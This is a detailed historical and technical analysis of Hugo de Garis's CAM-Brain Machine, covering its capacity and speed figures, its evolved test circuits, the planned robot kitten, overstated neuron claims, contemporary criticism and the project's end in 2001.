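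The technical report by de Garis and colleagues is inconsistent about that limit, giving each module 92 inputs in one passage and 180 in others. The larger number follows from the geometry. Each face of the cube has 60 entry points, but opposite faces share theirs because the cube wraps around, so there are 3 × 60 = 180. McLennan noticed in March 1999 that the number varied between documents, with 188 the latest value, and found no explanation. The specification by Buller and colleagues may explain the 188, since it has 64 points per face, which makes 3 × 64 = 192, and subtracting the four output points leaves 188.

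The figure of 92 may be left over from an earlier design. The report's cover is dated April 2000, but according to its text, it was written in December 1998, when delivery was expected in the first quarter of 1999. Its numbers therefore describe a planned machine. De Garis and Korkin say that research with the finished machine began only in December 1999.

### How often each module got a turn

If 32,768 modules share 11 million ticks per second, each module gets about 336, or 3.5 turns of 96 ticks. De Garis and colleagues report 288 ticks per second, or exactly three turns, which matches the 9.42 MHz clock.

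This falls well short of the group's requirement of 10 to 20 turns per second. The machine could give ten turns per second to at most about 11,500 modules, with up to 13 million neurons, or 20 turns per second to about 5,700 modules. The CBM was therefore fast enough to run the group's example of a 10,000-module "insect-like" brain at ten turns per second, but not the largest brain it could store.

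Other accounts obscured this limit. McLennan wrote that the machine could update all 32,000 modules 10 to 20 times per second, apparently presenting the group's requirement for real-time control as a result. Bioprocess Online reported that the machine would cycle through all the modules 300 times per second. That is roughly the number of ticks each module receives per second, and nearly a hundred times the number of turns.

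The low rate could also have made the robot kitten slow to react. Suppose a signal has to pass through 20 modules in sequence. If the machine runs the modules in that order, each can use the new output of the one before it, and the signal can get through in a single cycle of about 0.3 seconds. In the worst order, every module has to wait for the next cycle, and the signal takes nearly six seconds. The designers had rejected spike counting because they feared delays of this kind. Avoiding them in a full brain would have required arranging the modules in a suitable order, and even that would not have helped with signals that travel in loops.

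### From 38 million neurons to 75 million

In November 1999, Buller and colleagues published specifications, based on figures from Korkin, for a later version of the machine. That version could hold 64,640 modules of 1,152 neurons each, for a total of 74,465,280 neurons.

| | December 1998 design | November 1999 version |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA chips | 72 | 72 |
| Memory for modules | 1.18 gigabytes | 1.18 gigabytes |
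| Modules | 32,768 | 64,640 |
| Maximum neurons | 37.7 million | 74.5 million |
| Fastest clock | 11 MHz | 9.47 MHz |
| Cell updates per second | 152 billion | 131 billion |
| Ticks per module per second, full brain | 336 | 147 |
| Turns per module per second, full brain | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The chips and the main memory had not grown, so the extra neurons must have come from storing each module in about half the space. If a module took up 256 bytes on each board instead of 512, 65,536 modules would fit. The actual number is 896 lower, perhaps because the machine used some of the memory for something else. With 256 bytes for 192 cells, each cell would have about ten bits, which should be enough because a finished axon or dendrite cell needs only its type and one direction.

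The new version held nearly twice as many neurons but had a slower clock, so the number of turns per module in a full brain fell by more than half. Buller and colleagues wrote that the machine could update such a brain "almost 150 times per second". This is correct for ticks, but the modules would exchange signals only one and a half times a second. If the modules took their turns in the worst order, a signal would need 13 seconds to pass through 20 of them.

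Doubling the number of modules increased the brain's nominal capacity, but a full brain would have been less useful for controlling a robot. The machine's speed set a lower limit on the number of modules than its memory did, and that limit had fallen from about 11,500 modules at ten turns per second to about 9,900.

### In what sense was this evolvable hardware?

The CBM's engineers designed one circuit for a cell and copied it 13,824 times. The chromosome went into the registers, which hold the data that a circuit works on, and its bits selected what each copy would do. Evolution therefore changed the chromosome but not the circuits, although de Garis and Korkin present the CBM as a product of evolvable hardware. Thompson's genetic algorithm, by contrast, had written the configuration bits, so every candidate was a different electronic circuit.

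The genetic algorithm in effect evolved the machine's settings rather than its parts. One chromosome might make a growing branch turn left at a certain cell and another might make it go straight, but the same logic gates carry out both instructions. In their technical report, de Garis and colleagues call this approach "function-level" evolvable hardware and describe the cell's circuit as non-evolvable. They add that the CBM could also support gate-level evolution, in which the genetic algorithm changes the circuit itself, but the artificial brain did not rely on it.

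The choice of chip had more to do with speed and convenience. De Garis and Korkin list three reasons why researchers liked the Xilinx series: the company published the chip's architecture, random configurations did not destroy the chip, and users could change a few bits without reloading the rest. Protection from random configurations mattered a great deal for experiments like Thompson's, but less for the CBM, where the random bits were only data. It was more useful to the CBM that outside electronics could read and write any register directly, which made it practical to swap modules in and out.

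Xilinx had stopped making the chips used in the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) by the time de Garis and Korkin wrote, but the two men had bought theirs before supplies ran out. Anyone who wanted to build many more CBMs would probably have had to redesign the machine for another chip.

### The part left to people

The brain architects still had to design the brain as a whole. They could draw the connections between modules with the software that engineers use for circuit diagrams. The CBM's own software would then turn the drawing into the list in memory, but no program checked whether the plan made sense as a brain.

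De Garis and colleagues sketched a system of about ten modules that would recognise handwritten capital letters. One module might detect three lines that meet at the middle of the left-hand side, which would suggest an A, E, F, H or P. Other modules would detect other features, and simple logic modules would combine the results. A final group would pick the letter with the strongest response, usually by having each candidate suppress the others. They warned that building this last part from their modules "might not be trivial". They planned to start with systems of this size, then move on to hundreds, thousands and finally tens of thousands of modules.

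They expected human creativity to replace the speed of evolution as the bottleneck. They assumed that an evolutionary engineer would need half an hour to specify a module's inputs, target output, scoring and links to other modules. Specifying 32,000 modules would therefore take 16,000 hours, or two years for four engineers who each worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else. A brain of a million modules would take 120 engineers. Brain architects would divide up the work, and the engineers could be anywhere in the world, since the group already used internet telephony every day to talk with collaborators.

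The estimate covers only the routine work. It leaves out designing the brain's architecture, which de Garis and colleagues called probably the biggest challenge. It also includes no time for testing groups of modules together or for respecifying a module that fails to evolve, although the researchers acknowledged that not all modules evolve as desired.

De Garis and Korkin later estimated that 64,000 modules would require a team of 16, which was four times as many people for twice as many modules as in their earlier estimate. They still assumed half an hour per module, so each engineer would spend only about 1,000 hours a year writing specifications.

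## What did the evolved circuits do?

The plan for the artificial brain assumed that evolution would usually produce the module an engineer specified. The main evidence for this is a set of test circuits that de Garis and colleagues described in December 1998. They evolved all of them in software, because Genobyte had not yet delivered the CBM. A few months later, McLennan mistakenly credited the modules to the machine. Buller and colleagues added two more circuits in 1999, again in software.

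| Circuit | Population | Generations | Result | Tested on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 15 | about 20 | 240 of 256 | No |
| Timer | 24 | about 150, later 50 | 130 of 130 | No |
| Multiple timer | 30 | about 100 | 0.957 of the maximum | No |
| Switchable circuit | not stated | not stated | 42 more spikes with the switch off | No |
| Square-wave detector | not stated | not stated | 48 more spikes for one wave than the other | No |
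| Line-motion detector | not stated | several hundred | 35 more spikes for a moving line than for noise | New noise, same line |
| Frequency-to-delay converter | not stated | typically hundreds | 0.974 | No |
| Erasable memory | not stated | typically hundreds | 1.0 | Yes, 32 examples |

The last column matters because a circuit can do well on the few inputs that guided its evolution and still fail on others.

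### Exclusive or

De Garis and colleagues tried exclusive or (XOR) early on, since failure at something so simple would have cast doubt on the approach. Two inputs each sent either all 1s or all 0s for 64 ticks. The output was supposed to be all 1s if exactly one input was on, and all 0s otherwise. Each correct bit earned a point, so the maximum over the four cases was 4 × 64 = 256. The best module scored 240.

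Delays account for all 16 missing points. With only A on, the output stayed at 0 for seven ticks before the 1s began, and with only B on, it stayed at 0 for eight. With both on, the circuit produced one wrong spike at tick 8, when A's signal had arrived but B's had not. After that, the two signals cancelled out.

The task was easier than it looks, though, because every dendrite cell in the model that de Garis and colleagues describe already applies XOR to its inputs. Evolution may only have had to bring both signals to the same branch, in which case the neurons contributed little.

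### Timers

The timer received a constant input and had to produce 30 ticks of silence, 20 ticks of spikes and then 20 ticks of silence. It grew in a smaller block of about 4,000 cells, with about 150 neurons. Each correct bit earned one point in the opening silence, three during the spikes and two in the closing silence. These weights helped because a module that never fires gets 50 of the 70 bits right, or 71 per cent, but only 54 per cent of the points. Evolution reached a perfect score in about 150 generations. A few days later, the researchers filled about 90 per cent of the possible neuron sites and got the same result in about 50 generations.

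They then asked for two pulses within 110 ticks. A correct bit was worth 12 points at the start and 1 at the end, to favor getting the early part right first. The score levelled off at 0.957 of the maximum, compared with 0.72 for a module that never fires. Six bits were wrong, all because the output switched late. The first pulse began three ticks late and ended one tick late, and the second began and ended one tick late.

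Neither timer had to respond to anything, so these experiments measured how well evolution could store a fixed pattern in a circuit. The patterns were also short. In a full brain on the CBM, each module would get roughly 150 to 340 ticks per second, so the 110-tick pattern would last less than a second.

### A switch and two detectors

Three other circuits had to behave differently in two situations. De Garis and colleagues counted the spikes in the situation that should produce a strong response (S₁) and in the one that should produce a weak response (S₂), and scored each candidate as follows:

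score = 10,000 × (S₁ − S₂) + 0.001 × (S₁ + S₂), if S₁ is larger

score = 100 × (S₂ − S₁) + 0.001 × (S₁ + S₂), if S₂ is larger

Even a difference in the wrong direction raised a circuit's score, and the small last term favoured circuits that fired at all. A poor circuit could therefore still score higher than its rivals, which gave the search a starting point.

The switchable circuit had a constant input and a second input that acted as a switch. Over 90 ticks it fired 51 times with the switch off and 9 times with it on. The researchers found this very encouraging, because a brain would need modules that other modules could turn on and off.

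The square-wave detector had to distinguish the repeating patterns 111000 and 1111100000. It fired 62 times for the shorter pattern and 14 times for the longer one. Both patterns contain 45 spikes in 90 ticks, so the circuit had to use the timing of the spikes rather than their number, much as Thompson's circuit did with its two tones. But the researchers report tests on only these two patterns, and the module might respond to many others.

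They hoped to evolve a detector for each phoneme, or speech sound, by contrasting it with a random signal. This would have made the problem worse, because a detector that had only had to reject noise might respond to any speech sound.

De Garis and colleagues considered the line-motion detector significant for the whole project. They modelled it on the work of the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering cells in the cat's visual system that respond to lines at particular orientations and speeds. The module had a 12 × 12 grid of input points. In one test, the top row fired at the first tick, the next row at the second and so on, like a horizontal line moving down the cat's field of view. In the other, 12 randomly chosen points fired at each tick. Both tests supplied the same number of spikes, but the module fired 35 more times for the line.

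Because the noise was different each time, the module had to handle inputs it had never received. After several hundred generations, the five best modules had leads of 31, 34, 35, 30 and 29 spikes. That is decent evidence that they could reject noise, although the published example still fired on every other tick by the end of the noise test. But the line was always the same, and De Garis and colleagues report no test with a vertical line, a line moving upwards or a slower one. Those tests would have shown whether the module responded to a particular orientation and speed, as the cat's cells do, or to any orderly input.

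### A memory and some curves

Buller and colleagues evolved a frequency-to-delay converter, a circuit that waits longer before it starts firing when its input spikes arrive less often. Its score of 0.974 was measured only on the examples used to evolve it.

Their erasable memory unit is the best-tested circuit the project published. It was meant to fire continuously after four consecutive spikes at one input and stop after four at the other. It scored a perfect 1.0 on 32 examples that were not used to evolve it. It also worked with three spikes and almost worked with two, but did not respond to a single spike. The module had clearly evolved a general behavior, although engineers can build a basic one-bit memory from two logic gates.

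Anticipating criticism, Buller and colleagues conceded that other neural networks could already recognise handwriting and drive cars, while theirs could only convert frequency to delay or serve as "a kind of flip-flop", a one-bit memory. They replied that the Wright brothers' airplane had also looked useless next to a train. They expected CoDi to win eventually because builders could keep adding modules and whole brains could evolve from their binary chromosomes. This prediction depends on being able to make many modules work together.

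The group also tried spike interval coding. De Garis and colleagues evolved a module whose output followed three periods of a sine wave, and a "halver" that turned a constant input of 600 into 300 and 400 into 200. When the target was a random curve, de Garis and Korkin found that the output followed it fairly well, but only for a limited time. They called this limit the module's "evolvable capacity". Longer curves would need several modules, each producing the curve for one slice of time.

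These circuits were still far from perception or control. The line detector's 144 input points already took up most of the 180 or so that a module could have, and its input contained only one moving line. No circuit in the set had to recognise an object or use a sensor reading to correct a movement. *A unified architecture for agent behaviors with selection of evolved neural network* (2006), a later paper on robot control, concludes that the group had tested its timers and detectors on very simple tasks and that they "did not show significant practicality". This seems fair, but the experiments did achieve their narrower aim of showing that small one-bit modules could evolve to perform a variety of simple functions.

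### What did the delivered machines evolve?

Research on the finished hardware began in December 1999, but simulation continued. The bibliography site researchr lists a 2000 conference paper by de Garis, Korkin and two co-authors, with a title that begins "Simulating the Evolution of 2D Pattern Recognition on the CAM-Brain Machine".

The first hardware results appeared in 2001 in three conference papers, including *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* by De Garis, Buller, de Penning and colleagues. The three nearly identical abstracts report results from "the hardware itself and not software simulations", but name no evolved circuit and give no score. They give the time for a run with 100 candidates and 100 generations as "a few seconds", longer than the advertised one second.

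In their abstracts for a workshop in Long Beach and a later congress in Seoul, de Garis and colleagues said that individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them. So in the project's last year, its researchers were still testing whether the machine could make good enough modules. The simulations had given them reasons for optimism but had not settled the question.

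### Did anyone connect the modules?

In January 1999 de Garis told Berkeley Lab that his task for the year was to design brain architectures, "starting with one module, then 10, 50 and up to 32,000". His group did publish ideas for larger systems, including a July 2000 workshop paper, cited in *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)*, on building multi-module systems from modules of limited capacity. But all three hardware papers from the following year still describe the multi-module brain as future work, and the project appears never to have published a working system of many modules.

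The closest thing came from researchers outside ATR, who used far fewer modules. At Yonsei University in Seoul, Song and Cho (1999), in *Rule-based integration of multiple neural networks evolved based on cellular automata*, used rules to combine several evolved networks to control a mobile robot. Related work used a simulator of the Khepera, a small wheeled research robot. *Robot action selection for higher behaviors with CAM-Brain modules* starts from the problem that a controller with only one module had difficulty producing complex behavior, so its robot chose one basic module at a time from a set that researchers had evolved or programmed. *Dynamic selection of evolved neural controllers for higher behaviors of mobile robot* describes a similar combination, in which the computer scientist Pattie Maes's action selection mechanism chose among the modules.

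These experiments made evolved modules useful as parts of a larger controller, which the ATR group's published tests had not done. But they avoided the hardest part of de Garis's plan, which was running thousands of modules that constantly signal one another. Choosing one module at a time is much easier because the modules that aren't in control cannot disturb the one that is.

### The robot kitten

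The brain was supposed to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, whose name combines the Japanese words for "robot", "child" and "cat". De Garis and colleagues said openly that they chose a kitten to attract media attention, which they hoped would bring in funding after 2001. They also wanted a demonstration that people without a PhD could appreciate. De Garis told Berkeley Lab that he would consider the kitten a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour.

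The robot kitten was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors: 14 in the legs, three in the neck, two in the torso, two in the tail, one for the mouth and one for the camera's zoom. According to McLennan, it would weigh about three kilos, run for 20 to 30 minutes on its battery and carry a camera, two microphones, a gyroscope and touch sensors. The CBM was far too large to fit inside, so it would control the kitten by radio. The planned behaviors included pouncing, playing with a ball, meowing with various emotions and showing a short attention span.

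Evolving these movements on a real robot would have taken too long. If each of 60,000 candidates needed a ten-second trial, a single module would have taken about a week of continuous testing. The group instead used Working Model 3D, a commercial program that simulates the forces on a machine. De Garis and colleagues admitted that this went against the philosophy of a project built around fast hardware, and called it "a necessary evil".

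Even the simulation was too slow for the detailed kitten model. McLennan reports that the group switched to a simple model made of blocks and chose approximate starting values by hand. The researchers planned to refine the results on the detailed model and then on a real robot. By March 1999 they had used only the block model, which could walk, veer left, bow, arch its back, stretch and do the breast stroke. They had not built a physical kitten, because it would cost tens of thousands of dollars and they first wanted to know whether evolved motion control would work.

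A reporter later watched Korkin demonstrate a virtual cat that walked, jumped and pranced across his laptop screen. The resulting profile, *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, attributes the cat's behavior to evolution within the CBM's neural network. But Korkin said that his team treated "the sequence of these motor actions for each fraction of time" as the chromosome. This means the genetic algorithm was evolving a list of motor commands, whereas a module's chromosome contains instructions for growing a neural network.

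McLennan describes the earlier movements as the work of neural modules, but his account contains a clue that they were not. The researchers could reasonably guess starting values for a list of motor positions, but they could hardly have written 91,008 bits of growth instructions by hand and expected the resulting network to make a kitten walk. De Garis and Korkin's account also supports Korkin's explanation. They evolved the motions in Working Model 3D and planned to use the results as target curves for control modules on the CBM.

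The cat on the laptop was therefore most likely playing back an evolved sequence of movements, not being controlled by an artificial brain. This was still a real result, since the commands had to work in a simulation with gravity and friction, but a fixed sequence cannot react to a ball or a waving finger.

Turning the sequence into neural control would have taken a lot of work. A module had at most four outputs, and de Garis and Korkin say engineers usually used only one because this made evolution easier. If each motor needed its own curve, a movement involving all 23 motors would take 23 single-output modules for every slice of time. They still expected the kitten to be running around the lab in about two years. The project ended before then, apparently without producing a physical kitten.

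### Circuits that nobody understood

After describing the line-motion detector, de Garis and colleagues wrote that they had "no idea how the circuit does what it does". They accepted this in exchange for circuits that could outperform human designs, and called the trade-off "superior engineering, but inferior science". They expected that once a brain had millions of modules, only "a few die-hard analysts" would want to know how a particular one worked.

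McLennan thought the group had given up too easily. The CBM's users knew the exact structure of every module, and in principle they could record every signal inside it and use a computer to look for patterns. He also pointed out that science often begins with the ability to reproduce something that nobody can yet explain. Thompson's method of holding cells constant would have been easier to apply to a simulated module, where the physics of the chip could not interfere. So the group didn't understand its circuits partly because it chose to spend its time on other work.

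The circuits also don't support the claim of superior engineering. De Garis and colleagues did not compare any of them with a human-designed alternative, and engineers routinely build timers and XOR circuits from a few standard parts. Evolution may have saved the group from working out how to perform these tasks with CoDi cells, but that would not show that people were unable to do it. A few years later, Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout tried designing networks for the machine by hand. Their 2003 paper, "Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine", is cited in *ATR artificial brain project* (Buller, Joachimczak and Liu, 2005).

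Not understanding the modules was also a practical problem for a brain builder. An engineer who understands a circuit can often predict how it will handle an unfamiliar input. Otherwise the only way to find out is to test it, and the group had tested most of its circuits on just a few inputs. In a connected brain, each module would receive whatever the others sent, including patterns no one had tried. If the kitten then fell over, its builders would have had to find the faulty module among thousands without knowing how any of them worked. De Garis used the unpredictability of evolved systems in his warnings about much more intelligent machines.

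## How many neurons were promised, and how many were delivered?

De Garis promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The finished CAM-Brain Machine had room for about 75 million, and the largest working network that his group described in print was a single module of at most 1,152 neurons. Accounts differ widely on how close the project came to its goal, partly because they use the word "neurons" for different things.

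### The claims and the deadlines

De Garis revised his forecasts often, and other people kept copies. In *de Garis brain project* (1996), Broderick posted a passage from de Garis's web page to a mailing list. Thirteen months later, he posted the new version in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (1997). De Garis also wrote abstracts for two talks at the Krasnow Institute. The first, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997), has the promised number in its title. In the second, *ATR's Artificial Brain Project* (1999), he dropped the number from the title and called a billion neurons the "original aim". In September 1999, lostkluster, a user of the technology site Slashdot, started a discussion titled *CAM-Brain*, in which another reader quoted the latest figures.

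| Date | Neurons | Machine due | Kitten due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A billion by 2001 | | | De Garis and colleagues |
| April 1996 | 100,000 on a poster, probably a million within a year | | | De Garis |
| November 1996 | "Already" 10 million, a billion by 2001 | | | Broderick |
| December 1996 | | Prototype in April 1997, full machine by the end of 1997 | | Leitl |
| 1997 | "Already" 10 million, a billion by 2001 | End of 1997 | End of 1997 | De Garis, first abstract |
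| December 1997 | "Already" 10 million, a billion by 2001 | Summer 1998 | April 1999 | Broderick |
| December 1998 | At most 40 million | First quarter of 1999 | | De Garis and colleagues |
| January 1999 | 40 million | In about two months | Within a couple of years | Berkeley Lab |
| September 1999 | At most 75 million | | | lostkluster |
| About 2000 | 75 million | In use since December 1999 | In about two years | De Garis and Korkin |
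| 2002 | 75 million, in the title of a paper | | | Researchr |

The machine entered research use two years after the date in the contract, a common delay for custom hardware. The kitten's delay is more revealing because de Garis's estimate of the time remaining grew from months in 1997 to two years by about 2000.

The target date for the brain stayed at 2001, but the number of neurons fell to a twenty-fifth of the original promise, then rose to about a thirteenth with the larger design. Some publications kept reporting the original figure. Bioprocess Online's January 1999 article gave nearly 40 million neurons near the top and a billion by 2001 further down. On 1 January 2000, Vision Systems Design (2000), a trade magazine, still described a billion-neuron brain by 2001 as Genobyte's long-term aim.

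### Why a billion seemed possible

In *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, an early web page, de Garis called a billion neurons "quite feasible because RAM is cheap". He wrote that the only bottleneck was the processor that updated the cells.

De Garis's 1996 article estimated how fast that processor would become. If the speed and density of electronic components doubled every two years, both would increase 16-fold in eight years, and a successor to the CAM-8 would be 16 × 16 = 256 times as fast. Ten such machines could evolve a billion neurons in about 19 months. The speed forecast was too low, since it implied about 51 billion cell updates per second and the CBM managed more than 130 billion. But de Garis noted that his estimates left out "the necessary human thinking time".

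The article is less consistent about space. It allows about 40 neurons per million cells in three dimensions, so a trillion cells would hold 40 million neurons. Yet one heading gives a billion neurons for a trillion-cell machine, while the article's list of estimates gives 25 trillion cells for that many neurons. The later CoDi model solved this problem by allowing one neuron in every 12 cells, so a billion neurons would need only 12 billion cells.

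In 1997 de Garis described modules of roughly 100 neurons each, so the 10,000 modules he planned for the kitten would have contained about a million neurons. *CoDi-1Bit* (Gers, de Garis and Korkin, 1998) lists a July 1997 conference paper whose title refers to the same number, describing a machine that runs a "Million Neuron Artificial Brain". At 100 neurons per module, a billion neurons would have required ten million modules.

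De Garis had a plan for ten million modules that ran until 2005. He wanted Japan to set up a national "J-Brain Project" with 2,000 evolutionary engineers. According to the web page that Broderick copied in December 1997, the brain and its staff would grow tenfold at each stage.

| Period | Modules | Engineers | Neurons, at 100 per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 100,000 | 20 | 10 million |
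| 2001–2002 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 100 million |
| 2003–2005 | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 1 billion |

We calculated the last column from his figures. On this schedule the brain would have had a tenth of the promised neurons in 2001, although the same web page says the group expected "to achieve our target on time". Larger modules could have made up the difference, because a million CBM modules with a neuron at every site would hold 1.15 billion neurons. The plan would still have needed 200 engineers, but de Garis led a small group in one department of a private laboratory.

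De Garis wrote that his boss at ATR hoped Japan would build a brain of ten billion neurons between 2000 and 2010. De Garis and Korkin later imagined similar national projects in America, Europe and China, and a world market worth a trillion dollars within about ten years.

### What counted as a neuron?

The project's claims mix up three quantities. Capacity is the number of neurons that fit in a machine's memory. Evolved neurons belong to circuits that a genetic algorithm has shaped to perform some function. Connected neurons work together in one running system, as neurons in a brain do. Only the number of connected neurons measures progress towards an artificial brain, and it was always by far the smallest of the three.

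The habit of quoting capacity started early. In April 1996 de Garis had an eight-square-metre poster of 100,000 neurons that the group had grown on the CAM-8, and his article refers to "today's 100,000-neuron artificial brain". The evolutionary tests in the same article used much smaller networks, such as a simple retina with 16 input neurons.

The claim of 10 million appeared a few months later, and its wording grew stronger over time. In November 1996 the web page said "We already have 10 million neurons", and the 1997 abstract said that the group had "already created neural circuits" containing that many. The figure probably came from a new, more compact neural model. *CAM-Brain* (Gers and de Garis, 1997) reported that this model could grow a structure of several million neurons in the CAM-8's space of 128 million cells. If the model used the later CBM's spacing of one neuron per 12 cells,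 that space would hold 10.7 million neurons.

These 10 million neurons could not all have been evolved. At 100 neurons per module, they would have required 100,000 modules, and the CAM-8 took up to 69 minutes to evolve one. Even at a tenth of that time per module, the work would have taken well over a year, and the group had developed the new model only that summer. The CAM-8 also could not have run the neurons usefully as one system. At 200 million updates per second, it could update 128 million cells only about 1.6 times per second, so a signal would have needed more than 12 seconds to travel 20 cells. The claim is defensible if it means that the structures were grown in memory, but most readers of the abstract would have taken it to mean something closer to a working brain.

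The Guinness record has the same weakness. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* credits the CBM with 74.5 million neurons, the capacity in the published specifications, and reports that the 2001 edition named it the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain". In September 1999, three months before anyone used the machine for research, the Slashdot post had announced the coming entry, so the group expected the record before it had evolved anything on the hardware.

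The other two counts were far lower. The group had described about a dozen evolved circuits in print, which together would contain fewer than 14,000 neurons even with every site filled. Volunteers had run hundreds of other evolutions on their PCs, but even a thousand full modules would contain only 1.15 million neurons. The group had published no working system that connected neurons across more than one module. Guinness gave the CBM a record as an artificial brain, but it was an unusual and complex computer for holding one.

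De Garis and colleagues wrote in December 1998 that the goal of a billion neurons was "still reachable if we really want". They were right about capacity, since 27 machines of the original design would have had enough memory. But to fill that memory with evolved circuits, engineers would have had to specify about 870,000 modules. The group estimated half an hour per module, which comes to more than 200 years of work for one person.

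### Doubts at the time

In a note that Leitl forwarded in January 1997, de Garis described the general reaction to his work as "wait and see", with some scepticism because of the billion neurons, and predicted that the CBM would change this. He told Berkeley Lab in January 1999 that his laboratory was "a bit fringey", but that people would soon begin to take the work seriously. By then his group was arguing that the exact number of neurons mattered less than how well the modules evolved.

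McLennan's paper of March 1999, written for the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's seminar "AI Hope and Hype", is the most careful outside assessment from the period. His main objection was that the group thought humans couldn't design even a single module, yet left them to design the connections among 32,000. McLennan thought connecting the modules was harder by several orders of magnitude, and he found it odd that no one seemed to have considered evolving the architecture too. He also noticed that the planned behaviors overlapped. For example, playing with a ball would include striking out with a paw, which was listed separately.

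Despite this, McLennan judged that the group was "not far behind" its schedule and gave it the benefit of the doubt. This was too generous, because even the capacity of 40 million neurons that he compared with the promised billion was only 4 per cent of the target, and he mistook simulated modules for work done on the machine itself.

Bioprocess Online reported that some experts questioned whether ever-bigger neural networks would explain anything fundamental about cognition, such as how a brain represents the world. Korkin replied that the CBM's network had "a much higher degree of biological relevance" than others. With its branching axons and dendrites, it did look more like nerve cells than most artificial networks of the time did, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the group did not understand how its own circuits worked.

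Readers on Slashdot were blunter. One pointed out that the group had not yet built its 32,000-module brain but expected a billion neurons soon afterwards. Another, who had worked on a team of robot footballers at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the project had evolved only "some primitive motions in a simulator", and that Sony had needed about two years to get a four-legged robot that worked in simulation to walk in the real world. A former member of the MIT group behind the CAM-8 passed on an undergraduate's opinion that de Garis's ideas were "kinda flaky", but thought the planned hardware sounded perfectly reasonable. We can't check these commenters' credentials, but the comparison with Sony was a good one because the kitten never got past the simulator. Another reader argued that the breakthrough would come from finding the right architecture, not from having enough neurons, which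 is close to McLennan's objection.

De Garis and Korkin wrote that they had chosen the kitten to "silence our critics", since anyone who watched it play would see that it had a brain behind it. This was a fair test, and a far better one than a neuron count, but the project ended before they ran it.

The profile *Hugo de Garis*, written during his time at Starlab, praises the CBM as a huge boon to AI research but notes that a user had to specify the exact output for each input, which does not suit tasks such as learning to deal with other minds. The profile lists a billion neurons for the kitten as a short-term goal. De Garis says in it that "real AI" was "still many decades away" and that existing tools were too primitive.

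### Machines that passed a billion

By early 2024, Intel had built a computer with a capacity of more than a billion neurons. The machine, Hala Point, is neuromorphic, meaning that its chips have circuits that imitate networks of spiking neurons. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 processors have a total capacity of 1.15 billion neurons. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes a system the size of a microwave oven, which the laboratory intended for research on brain-based computing.

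Zhejiang University in China went further in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it combines 960 chips and supports more than two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes this as roughly equal to a macaque's brain. But Darwin Monkey's figures work out to about 50 synapses per neuron, while neurons in a real cortex typically have thousands.

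Comparisons with animals suggest abilities that a neuron count can't establish. Notebookcheck's *Intel Hala Point unveiled as the world's largest neuromorphic system* likens Hala Point to an owl's brain, but an owl's neurons are wired to fly and hunt, while Hala Point's do whatever its users program them to do. According to a footnote in Intel's announcement, which Silicon Saxony republished, the company tested Hala Point's performance by running a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each on random noise. The network had about 30 million neurons, nearly as many as the CBM's original capacity, but it wasn't performing any task. The test was still a sensible way to measure speed and energy use, which don't depend on whether the network computes anything useful.

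Another Guinness World Records entry, *Most advanced synthetic human brain*, describes Blue Brain, a simulation that in 2011 joined 100 virtual columns of human cortex, each with some 10,000 neurons. Its one million neurons were about a seventy-fifth of the number in the CBM's record, but they were connected in a single network. The Blue Brain team expected to simulate a complete human brain by 2023, but it also missed its deadline.

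## Why did the project end in 2001, and what came after it?

The CAM-Brain project ended in 2001 because both laboratories that hosted it closed. On 28 February, ATR closed the laboratory where the work had begun, and on 12 June, Starlab, de Garis's new employer in Brussels, shut down. The builder of Starlab's machine had already switched it off over an unpaid bill. These events don't explain why the project had produced no working brain after eight years, and de Garis faced some of the same problems when he tried again in China with different hardware.

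### The planned end at ATR

ATR ran its laboratories as companies with a fixed lifespan. Most of their money came from the Japan Key Technology Center, a government-backed body that invested in research companies. Masanobu Higashida, an ATR director, wrote in *Toward the Next Stage of ATR* (2000) that de Garis's laboratory would close in early 2001 "as scheduled in the planning stage in 1993". He also mentioned "certain problems" with funding research through investment. According to a history published by ATR, the center invested only until 2001.

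The closure was therefore not a judgment on the artificial brain, which was a small part of the laboratory's work. Its researchers also studied speech, hearing, vision and the control of movement. ATR reported in the winter 2001 issue of its journal that the laboratory had started in March 1992, cost about 16 billion yen and employed 60 to 80 researchers. Its president noted that the American magazine Business Week had ranked it fourth in the world in biologically inspired information technology for its work on evolution. In the foreword, though, Higashida admitted that "making a brain" was still a long way off. He recalled a developer at a robot show saying that current robots had less than a hundredth of the abilities of Astro Boy, the robot hero of a Japanese comic.

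Research on artificial brains continued for a while after the laboratory closed. ATR moved some of the researchers to a new division in April 2000. "Artificial brains and emotion" was the first topic of a project there under Katsunori Shimohara, who had written the main report on the CBM with de Garis and Korkin. Shimohara then led a larger programme from January 2002 to March 2006. A Japanese government summary, NICT's *人間情報コミュニケーションの研究開発*, lists evolutionary systems among the programme's topics but not artificial brains. As late as 2005, Buller titled a paper "ATR artificial brain project".

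### The machine in Brussels

De Garis had arranged his next job well before the laboratory closed. Starlab already listed him among its research staff in November 1999, according to a mailing-list message quoted by Spudboy100 (1999). The entrepreneur Walter de Brouwer had founded Starlab with Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab, and its scientists worked on everything from intelligent clothing and stem cells to the possibility of time travel. The message's writer doubted that Starlab could compete in so many fields at once and called its website "starry-eyed" for a business receiving millions of euros.

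Most of what we know about the CBM at Starlab comes from de Garis. In August 2002 Broderick posted de Garis's account to a mailing list under the title *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. De Garis doesn't name the other two men involved, but Starlab's chief executive was de Brouwer, and the "hardware colleague" who designed the machine was clearly Korkin.

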